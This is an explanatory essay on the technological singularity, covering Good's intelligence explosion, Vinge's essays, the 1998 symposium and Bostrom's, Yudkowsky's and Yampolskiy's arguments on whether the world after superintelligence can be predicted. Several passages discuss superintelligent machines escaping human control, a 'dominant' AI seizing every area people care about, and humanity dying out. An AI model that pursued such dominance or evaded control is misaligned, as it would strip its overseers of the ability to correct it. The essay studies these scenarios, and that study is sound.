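# Forecasting the world after a technological singularity, and why single technology trends predict it poorly

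## What a technological singularity is, and what a forecast of the world after it would say

A technological singularity is a supposed transition after which present models of human affairs no longer apply. Most writers attribute it to the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, which might be computers, biologically enhanced people, or people very closely integrated with machines. The post-singularity world is the state of affairs that follows: who or what exists, who holds power and makes decisions, and to what ends. People have used the word "singularity" for several ideas since the 1950s. Some allow forecasts of that world, but at least one rules them out by definition.

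### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled discussing how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and judged that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress.

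In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine would be better at it than its human designers and could therefore design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and Good called the resulting feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence", meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly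 all intellectual work.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first use of the word in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, became the standard reference. In it, he argues that technology will soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the change will be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of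 October 2026, that period has not ended.

He expected progress to speed up after the event, arguing by analogy with the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, and natural selection has to try out every variation in the world itself. Humans can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds able to run such simulations much faster than humans do would have a comparable advantage over them.

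He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and speed alone was not enough. Without such intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In that scenario, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design, and performance curves would level off in the early 2000s. Progress would end, though people would have very powerful computers and might regard the period as a golden age.

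### What the metaphor implies

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, and often the point at which it goes to infinity. A simple growth equation shows the difference between a curve that merely rises fast and one that has such a point. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews models in which knowledge x grows at the rate

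x′(t) = g · x(t)^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ = 1 the curve is an ordinary exponential. It is finite at every date, and no year on it is special. With φ above 1 the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Take a starting level of 1 and an initial growth rate of 2 per cent a year: the exponential doubles about every 35 years for ever, while the curve with φ = 2 doubles after 25 years, doubles again twelve and a half years later, and becomes infinite in year 50.

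Hardly anyone believes that anything real would become infinite, but Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the subject as unphysical. He argues that a model with an infinite point can still fit the present and the near future, so long as we remember that some factor outside the model will take over before that point. Vinge meant something similar. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he said he had borrowed the term from mathematics, where it can mark the loss of some regularity, and from physics, where it marks a place at which the rules change profoundly. He said that what lies beyond such a place is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

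"Less predictable" is a matter of degree. Defining the singularity in terms of failing models does not settle whether anyone can forecast the world after it, because a person whose model fails may still find a better one.

### The 1998 symposium and Bostrom's three claims

The economist Robin Hanson ran the first organised written examination of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson himself; Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered each commentator, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum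 for people interested in radical technological change. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished comments from the exchange under the same title in an anthology.

The main objection was to Vinge's suggestion that superhumans would be unknowable. This surprised him, because earlier audiences had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, which these commentators mostly accepted. In his replies, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible fairly soon if technical progress continues, and that the progress that follows would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. He was still drawn to the stronger claim, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it.

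Bostrom's comment dealt with the word itself. He found that it ran together three claims:

- Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds far more intelligent than humans come into existence.
- Unpredictability: people beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

None of these implies another. Change could become very fast without any superhuman mind, for instance if engineers built machines that make products by placing molecules in designed positions (molecular nanotechnology). Bostrom did not think this would amount to a singularity, and Vinge agreed. Superintelligence could also arrive gradually. Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff" that lasts years, with people arguing about when it began and ended, as well as a "hard takeoff" that might take less than a hundred hours. He called very fast change only a plausible side effect of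 superintelligence. An economy of ordinary humans could also become unpredictable if it grew so tightly interconnected that it went through a crisis after which nobody's models worked. Sandberg lists that possibility as a separate meaning of "singularity".

Suppose superintelligence arrives and changes the world within months, and people had correctly described the main features of the result in advance. Bostrom pointed out that whether this counts as a singularity is purely a question about words. One could say that no singularity happened, or that one happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. But if unpredictability is part of the definition, then the main question about the world after a singularity, whether it can be predicted, is settled before anyone looks at the evidence.

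If a singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it depends on who is predicting and when, as Bostrom (1997) observed in the mailing-list message *Re: Black Goo*. No singularity would occur for someone who found a way to say something meaningful about the far future of intelligence, however explosively computing power grew. A more exact term for what such definitions describe is a prediction horizon, the point in time beyond which an observer's forecasts of a given quantity are no better than guesses made without evidence. The same observer can have a near horizon for one quantity and a distant one for another. For example, an astronomer can predict the time of an eclipse decades ahead but may be unable to predict the weather a month ahead.

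### Three schools and their contradictions

In 2007, nine years after the symposium, Yudkowsky sorted the literature again in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that supported his work. He sorted it by argument, because he thought a definition alone proves nothing, and found three schools. Each makes a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

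| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which allow fairly precise dates for new technologies | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
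| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims are broadly compatible. Accelerating technology would bring the means of improving minds sooner, improved minds could improve themselves further, and a world that they shape would be strange to us. But the strong claims contradict each other. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, past the date at which they expect machines to overtake humans. Yudkowsky shows that this person has contradicted both other schools. They have predicted something about a world that nobody can predict, according to the strong event-horizon claim. They have also assumed that progress keeps its old pace, while the strong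 intelligence-explosion claim is that the pace must change once the researchers are machines that think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The event horizon and intelligence explosion views also contradict each other. The first holds that everything after the first smarter-than-human mind is absolutely unpredictable, while the second predicts that minds will then rise rapidly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares this rise to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggered only 0.9, a single initial improvement would lead to ten in all and the process would die out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round would bring more than a hundred times as many improvements as the first. Nobody knows which figure is right, but anyone who argues for the higher one is forecasting a period that the event horizon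 view says can't be forecast.

Kurzweil, Good and Vinge describe different things, so citing Kurzweil for the date, Good for the speed and Vinge for the unpredictability of what follows does not give three sources for the same conclusion. Sandberg later counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use. One of them, the inflexion point, is when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is almost the reverse of what most readers would take the word to mean.

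### When, by what path, and what comes after

A forecaster can ask when the transition will happen, how it will happen, or what the world will be like afterwards. The literature contains answers to all three questions, often on the same page.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is a forecast of timing. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also addresses timing, making the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The length of the transition is a question of timing too, and Hanson argued in the open discussion of 1998 that it was the real point of dispute. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might build superhuman AIs over the next billion years and come to live in a world we can hardly envision. Vinge was proposing that the AIs would appear within decades and that such a world would follow within a few years. Hanson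 found this radical and thought Vinge had not supplied the analysis to support it.

The path to a singularity is the technology or method that would produce it. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. Vinge named four routes, two of which involve enhancing human intelligence.

Forecasts of what the world would be like afterwards are rarer, but Vinge offered one despite his doubts. He wrote that the post-singularity world will have extremely high-bandwidth networks, and that its strongest minds will be able to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, so pieces of a self might be copied and merged. If he is right, the inhabitants of that world would not be separate individuals as humans are, and he doubted that a morality made for isolated, unchanging minds would suit them. He thought humanity might die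 out, or that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger systems, each so single-mindedly devoted to its task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital. In the best case he could imagine, humans would themselves become the superhuman minds and would treat kindly those who chose to stay unaltered.

Statements like these are conditional forecasts, which describe what follows if a stated condition holds and leave open whether it will hold. If S is the transition and C is some feature of the world afterwards, such as a single ruling intelligence, then someone who studies timing estimates P(S), the probability that the transition happens by a certain date. Someone who studies the post-singularity world estimates P(C | S), the probability of the feature given the transition. Any value of P(S) is compatible with any value of P(C | S). For example,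 two forecasters may agree that superintelligence will arrive in the 2040s, while one expects a single mind to control everything and the other expects millions of competing minds. If it does arrive in 2045, their being right about the date will be no reason to believe either of them about what comes next.

The two kinds of forecast also differ in when they can be tested. A prediction with a date fails if the event hasn't happened by then. A conditional forecast can't be tested until its condition is met, so it can't turn out wrong if the condition is never met.

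Good's record illustrates how little we can infer from one answer about another. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so he was wrong about when it would arrive. His guess about the path looks much better, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, although no one can confirm it until the machine exists. He declined to guess how the later machines, designed by ultraintelligent machines, would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

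The character of the world after a singularity is not wholly independent of the path to it, and forecasts often assume a particular path. In his 2005 talk, Vinge found many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He also saw some appeal in enhancing human intelligence, because researchers might then keep up with events for longer, but a friend had warned him that humans would bring millions of years of violent evolutionary history with them. A forecast of the world after a takeoff lasting decades may therefore be worthless for one lasting days, so a forecaster has to say which one the forecast assumes.

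## The argument that nothing after a singularity can be predicted

Vinge first met this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In a recollection quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when an author imagines a mind greater than his own. (Arbital is an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed.) In his 1993 essay, Vinge said that authors who tried to write specific stories about what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". He used stronger phrases elsewhere. In their comments for the 1998 symposium, Hanson and the physicist Michael Nielsen quote him as calling things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable", and Hanson also quotes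 him as saying that posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

A novelist has to say what the characters do and say, line by line. A forecaster can often manage with much less, so the wall that stops a novelist may not stop a forecaster. The claim that it stops both needs an argument, which one can reconstruct as follows:

1. To predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, one must be as smart as that mind.
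2. After the singularity, minds smarter than any human will shape everything important about the world.
3. If nobody can predict something exactly, nobody can usefully predict it at all.
4. Therefore no human can usefully predict the world after the singularity.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises.

### Exact prediction and the goldfish

A chess example supports the first premise. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Someone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

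Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so even a far greater intelligence can do no better than draw. A reader's comment on the same page points out that Deep Blue is a program, so a patient person could work through its calculations on paper and predict every move correctly. At one position a second, however, retracing one second's work by a machine that examines 200 million positions a second would take more than six years. The first premise therefore holds for people who must make their prediction before the event, as forecasters must.

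The goldfish analogy goes further, implying that we could not grasp even the general nature of a superhuman mind. Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, which has little to do with its being somewhat less intelligent than we are. He argued that humans crossed an important threshold when they acquired general language, which can express a vast range of claims, including claims about minds unlike their own. Even very stupid computers can work with almost any idea explained to them in enough detail, and groups can manage things that no single member understands. Hanson conceded that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw no reason why people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else.

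Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar case with hardware. A computer with 16 megabytes of memory can do things that a computer with 4 kilobytes cannot, but both are computers, and they differ less from each other than either does from a wristwatch. He saw no evidence that anything stands above us as a computer stands above a wristwatch. Vinge suggested the opposite in his essay when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog. They disagree about whether the step from human to superhuman is more like the step from dog to human or the step from a small computer to a large one. Nobody has examined a superhuman mind, so neither side can cite an example.

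In his reply to Hanson, Vinge was still drawn to the strong claim, but he described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but its vast unconscious would correlate far more information than any brain can. Being one would feel like being a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson had little objection to Vinge's milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In a September 1998 message, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

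The argument continued on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), where the programmer Hal Finney used a similar analogy, with insects instead of goldfish, and asked what insects can predict about people. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense, but their instincts contain a working model of the world, and that model often works for humans at the level of detail it covers. A butterfly flies away from large animals, and some of the humans it meets would like to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have flourished alongside people without understanding human institutions. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict simple things about posthumans while missing nearly all of their mental life.

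Finney's insect examples are of species that survived. Natural selection fitted their instincts to large animals over millions of years, as individuals with the wrong instincts died, and even then those instincts didn't prepare houseflies for insecticide. Humans would meet superhuman minds without any such history of trial and error. The examples show that a much simpler creature can hold true expectations about a more intelligent one, but not that our own expectations about superhuman minds are already correct.

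### Whether smarter minds would shape everything

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge's statement of the second premise: "The world will be driven by those other intelligences." Several commentators in 1998 doubted it. Nielsen defined a "dominant" AI as one that seizes control of every area in which humans care about being dominant. He thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would do this, since very intelligent people don't always seek power. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly compete for different things. If superintelligent machines wanted something we hardly use, large parts of human life might continue much as before and remain about as predictable as they are now.

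Vinge liked the example of the bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck in our part of the universe. Max More, who wrote the tribute to Vinge, argued in his 1998 comment that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Gregory Benford thought that any group that left the rest of humanity behind would still have to protect the physical things it needed from the people it had left. Vinge answered that such a group would soon have its own infrastructure.

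These objections lower the probability that smarter minds will run everything, but they don't help someone who wants to know what the world would be like if such minds did. Someone making a conditional forecast can assume the second premise, and the argument then depends on the third.

### Uncertain of the moves, confident of the result

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and proposed that we can predict something, to some degree, whenever we have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Requiring certainty would be too strict, since hardly anything apart from sunrise would qualify. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. By Nielsen's standard, a completely unpredictable world would be one in which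 we had no reason to think any possible future more likely than any other. He found it ridiculous to claim this of a world dominated by AI, though he was unsure how much anyone could say about its social, political and economic institutions.

Chess shows how good a forecast can be when exact prediction fails. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

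E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. At 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A grandmaster rated 2,600 should therefore take about 99 points from a hundred games against a club player rated 1,800. The club player can't write down the grandmaster's moves in advance, but can be almost certain of losing the match.

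Deep Blue's own victory was much closer. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score as 3.5 to 2.5, or 58 per cent of the points. The formula would convert that to a lead of about 58 rating points, though six games are too few to measure a rating. Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that later programs are far stronger.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of knowledge, in which we become less sure of an agent's next action and more sure of the final result as we become more convinced of its ability. To show that these two beliefs are separate, Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible moves before every turn. If it has twenty legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each one 5 per cent and be well calibrated. RandomBlue picks its moves at random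 using her probabilities, so her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue, so her knowledge that Deep Blue will win can't be contained in her probabilities for its moves.

The same surprising move also means different things in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought unlikely, she should suspect that it has found a better move than any she saw, and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes that move, it has probably blundered.

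We can also learn from what an agent builds without knowing its purpose. If we found an enormous alien machine with superconducting cables running through it, we could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know why. Vinge himself once guessed that any goal might be attainable after the singularity if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He granted that Nielsen had found exceptions, but the guess is still a forecast of results that doesn't specify the methods, which is the kind of forecast the third premise rules out.

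### What the chessboard leaves out

The confidence in the chess example depends on knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do. Suppose the amateur knew that a machine was 800 points stronger than she was but thought it equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose. If it wanted to lose, it would almost always succeed, with an expected score of about 0.01. Her overall expectation would be

½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5

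which is what she would have expected from an opponent of her own strength. She would know that the game would be lopsided but have no idea in whose favour. In general, if g stands for the goals an agent might have, the probability of an outcome O is the sum, over all those goals, of P(g) × P(O | g). Great ability pushes each P(O | g) towards 0 or 1. It tells us nothing about P(g), and when the candidate goals are numerous and incompatible, most of the uncertainty lies there. Bostrom's comment of 1998 addressed this gap by asking which values the creators of a superintelligence would be likely to give it.

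Ratings also need a record of games, and a mind that does not yet exist has none. Because ratings compare two particular players, even a huge lead over humans would not help predict a contest between two superhuman minds. If they were evenly matched, the rating difference d would be 0 and each would have an expected score of 0.5, so a world of well-matched rivals would be much harder to forecast than a world with one unopposed ruler.

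Chess has fixed rules and a closed board. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers what happens without those limits. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable, relative to us, when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than we are if it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to think about.

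Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can build strategies on them. For example, people in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But if they had seen a drawing of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would not have recognised it as a solution, because they did not know the facts it relies on.

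They could still have made a Vingean forecast. If they had known that a far more capable engineer wanted the house cool, they could have bet on a cool house. But they would have missed the hot air blowing into the street, the power stations, and the cities that later grew up in deserts. Knowing an agent's goal helps us predict the result the agent wants, but it may help very little in predicting consequences the agent is indifferent to.

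Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats unpredictability as a serious limit. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if we know its final goals. The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's moves, and it doesn't rule out forecasting the result. But the specific actions may be what people most need to know. A system told to stop a river flooding a town might build a dam, move the town, or send the water through the next valley. We could predict that the town would stay dry without knowing whether the next valley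 would flood.

Nielsen's standard is also hard to apply when some possibilities are unknown. To assign unequal probabilities, a forecaster needs a list of possibilities, and an eleventh-century list of ways to cool a house would not have included the right one. The forecaster can add an entry for "something I have not thought of", but if that entry gets 60 per cent of the probability, the forecast won't be much use for planning. In an essay attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge sketched a world in which such a list might fail completely. Billions of reasoning systems merge and separate as their tasks require, and the losers of a competition live on as parts of the winners. There might be no answer to how many people would live in that world.

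The third premise is false as a general rule, since chess is a counterexample. But nobody has refuted a narrower claim, that when goals are unknown and strategies rely on facts we have not discovered, we may be able to foresee some results while missing others that matter more.

### Bostrom's reductio

Bostrom objected that the claim of unpredictability is very strong, because it means that nobody can know what the world will be like after a singularity, not just that we don't know now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring about a singularity in a desirable way, since they could not predict how their actions now would affect the world afterwards.

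The standard theory of rational choice makes the step explicit. Let A and B be two things that someone could do today, and let w stand for each way the world might be after the singularity, with value U(w). The difference between their expected values, so far as that later world is concerned, is the sum over every w of

[P(w | A) − P(w | B)] × U(w)

If nothing we know connects present acts with later worlds, the two probabilities are equal for every w, and the sum is zero for any A and B. Only effects before the singularity could then justify choosing one over the other. Preventing the singularity would be no easier to justify than hastening it, because nobody could compare the unknown world with the one it replaced. Absolute unknowability is therefore not a reason for caution, although people sometimes cite unknowability as one.

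This conclusion could be true even though it is unwelcome. A gesture made today may well affect the weather on a particular afternoon next year, but nobody can choose the gesture for that effect, however much they might like to. Bostrom's argument therefore identifies an unwelcome consequence of the claim that the later world is unknowable, but does not refute the claim on its own.

Some people who claim that nothing after a singularity can be predicted also recommend preparing for it, which is inconsistent. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", and that some ways of starting the process would be less harmful than others. He added that the right nudge might be hard to identify, as it is with an avalanche. But to prefer one beginning over another, he had to believe that the beginning affects which later worlds are likely. Yudkowsky gave a more extreme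 example in 1998. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same piece he wrote about the Earth and the Sun being reshaped into computing elements, and was confident that the change would be good.

A single case in which the two probabilities differ would turn the reductio into a refutation, and such cases are easy to find. Suppose someone burns the only manuscript of a poem that nobody remembers. A later superintelligence might reconstruct the poem from traces, but the poem is surely less likely to exist after the singularity than if the manuscript had survived. This refutes the claim in its absolute form, but whether larger choices have foreseeable effects remains an open question for each choice.

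### A wall or a horizon

Hanson wrote in his comment that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He rejected the idea of a wall, a date before which forecasts are informative and after which they are worthless.

The theory of chaos gives a precise model of fading. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially, so an initial error δ grows after a time t to δ·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent. Let Δ be the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ·e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the horizon:

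T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon defined earlier if Δ is the error of a guess made without any evidence about the current state. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that today's measurement is off by 0.1 degrees, and that a guess based only on the season is typically off by 3.2 degrees. The measurement error has to double five times to reach 3.2 degrees, so the horizon is ten days. A thermometer ten times as accurate extends the horizon to 16.6 days, and one a hundred times as accurate extends it to 23.3 days. Each tenfold improvement adds the same ln(10)/λ, about 6.6 days here, regardless of how accurate the data already were.

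AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball machine, where an atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position grows as large as the disks it bounces between after 12 bounces. If the disks are a few centimetres across, the error grows about fivefold at each bounce, so a measurement ten times finer would extend the prediction by only one or two bounces. But how far ahead one can predict depends on the question. Anyone who has played the game can predict that the ball will eventually roll out at the bottom, even though nobody can predict where it will be after 20 bounces.

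Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for human history, and the formula assumes that the forecaster has the right equations, which Vinge expected people to lose. But the formula suggests why a gradual horizon might look like a wall. If everything in a society happened a hundred times faster, λ would be a hundred times larger, and a horizon of ten years would shrink to about five weeks. Forecasters would still see as many events ahead as before. Things that did not speed up, such as the Earth's orbit, would keep their old horizons.

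Hanson tested the idea of a wall in another way in July 1998, a few weeks before the symposium's open discussion. A correspondent had agreed with the suggestion that forecasts made then about 2098 would, on average, be no better than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Hanson replied with a list of things to forecast: how many descendants the ancestor would have in 2098, how much they would weigh, how long they would live, how far apart they would live and what religion most of them would follow. If a rational person's probabilities now differ from the ancestor's, he argued, the later forecasts should be better, even if they are spread more widely. Suppose the ancestor was 99 per cent sure that the typical descendant would die before the age of 110, and someone who knows about modern biology and computing is only 80 per cent sure. If the ancestor turns out to be right, the second forecaster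 will have given the actual outcome about a fifth less probability than the ancestor did, but if the descendants live longer, the second forecaster will have given it twenty times as much.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed replacing "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer, can be reached from many directions, and keeps moving. He thought most people had already reached it, since they had no working model of the technical and social system around them, and that the future would keep looking about equally confusing to them. In his view, even those who had tried to understand how that system was changing had caught only glimpses. But he thought research organisations might develop increasingly accurate models of the whole system, even as it outran the understanding of unaided individuals. Sullivan also thought that the view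 depends on the observer, since progress looks bewildering to someone who imagines standing still while it passes, but the people who cause it revise their ideas as they go.

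## Whether one technology will drive the singularity

Many forecasters of the post-singularity world start by choosing a driver, the technology they expect to cause the singularity. In the 1980s and 1990s a popular choice was molecular nanotechnology, and today the usual choice is AI. But "AI will drive the singularity" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

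### Three meanings of "drive"

People who say AI will drive the singularity may be treating AI as part of the definition. If they use "singularity" to mean the arrival of superintelligent machines, then no other technology could cause one, and no observation could support or refute their claim. Under Vinge's wider definition, a world remade by genetically enhanced people would also count as a singularity.

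Another speaker may mean that AI will come first and cause the other changes, for example by doing the research that leads to new medicines, factories and weapons. We can investigate this by asking how far each candidate technology has advanced, what is holding it back, and whether progress in one speeds up the others.

A third may mean that the later world will consist of AI, with AI systems as its inhabitants and rulers. This is a claim about what lasts, and a technology that starts a change may not survive it. Vacuum tubes made electronic computing practical, and ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, contained about 18,000 of them. An observer in 1946 could have correctly concluded that vacuum tubes had begun a new age, but would have been wrong to expect them in the computers of 2026.

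A simple test shows when such a claim is speculation. An observation E favours a claim H over a rival claim K to the extent that the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | K)

is greater than 1. Suppose an AI company reports that its models write most of its code. That report is much more likely if AI is ahead of brain emulation than if it is behind, so it supports the claim that AI will come first. Now compare two later worlds. AI systems rule one of them, and in the other, people have used AI to enhance their own minds and rule it themselves. The report is about equally likely on the way to either, so it gives us almost no reason to expect one more than the other. A claim about a driver is speculation when this is true of everything anyone has observed so far. Speculation can still be careful and useful, but it doesn't justify confidence.

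### Vinge's four paths and his later ranking

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways technology might produce a greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. Vinge saw the number of paths as another reason to be confident that one of them would succeed.

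In the 1998 mailing-list exchange between Finney and colleagues, John Clark argued similarly that AI was only one path, and "you only need one path to go somewhere". If each of four paths had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. Someone who believed those figures should think a singularity likely, even though any particular path would probably fail. But the paths are not independent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would hold back all three. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one path succeeding would fall to 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent.

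Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building AI, although people mostly remember the essay for its claims about AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans, so he expected building on a human mind to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. Some of his proposed projects were modest, such as chess tournaments for human-computer teams. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity first.

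By September 1998 he had changed his mind. After remarking that betting was "really foolish", he ranked the possibilities on the mailing list from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff from a fine-grained distributed system, meaning a great many small computing devices spread widely and evolving together.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond existing methods of software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
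3. Amplified human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a scenario in which humanity and its machines grow into one larger organism. Vinge expected this takeoff to be gentle, and someone in an audience in 1982 had suggested to him that it had already happened centuries ago.

Vernor Vinge, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, ranked its failure to happen as the second most likely outcome, behind only one of the routes to it. That route had impressed him only since his 1993 essay. He gave no probabilities, and a ranking that changed so much in five years is weak evidence that any particular technology will drive the singularity. His reason for ranking failure second is also dated. He worried that programmers could not write sufficiently complex software, but today's neural networks acquire most of their complexity through training.

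### Whether the order of arrival matters

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom gave a reason to care less about which technology comes first. He thought the two most important were superintelligence and mature molecular nanotechnology, and that either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a human brain. Programmers might then use neural networks or genetic algorithms to produce a superintelligence within a few years. If the software proved too difficult, they could scan outstanding human brains and simulate them at high speed.

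The argument that superintelligence would lead to nanotechnology assumes that nanotechnology is held back mainly by a lack of intelligence. Max More pointed out in the same symposium that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If the laws of physics or chemistry don't allow the kind of machines Bostrom had in mind, even a superintelligence couldn't build them.

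The argument that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence assumes that hardware is the main obstacle. Chislenko doubted this. If programmers could already model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Bostrom acknowledged that superintelligence would be delayed if the software proved very hard to write and nobody could scan a brain.

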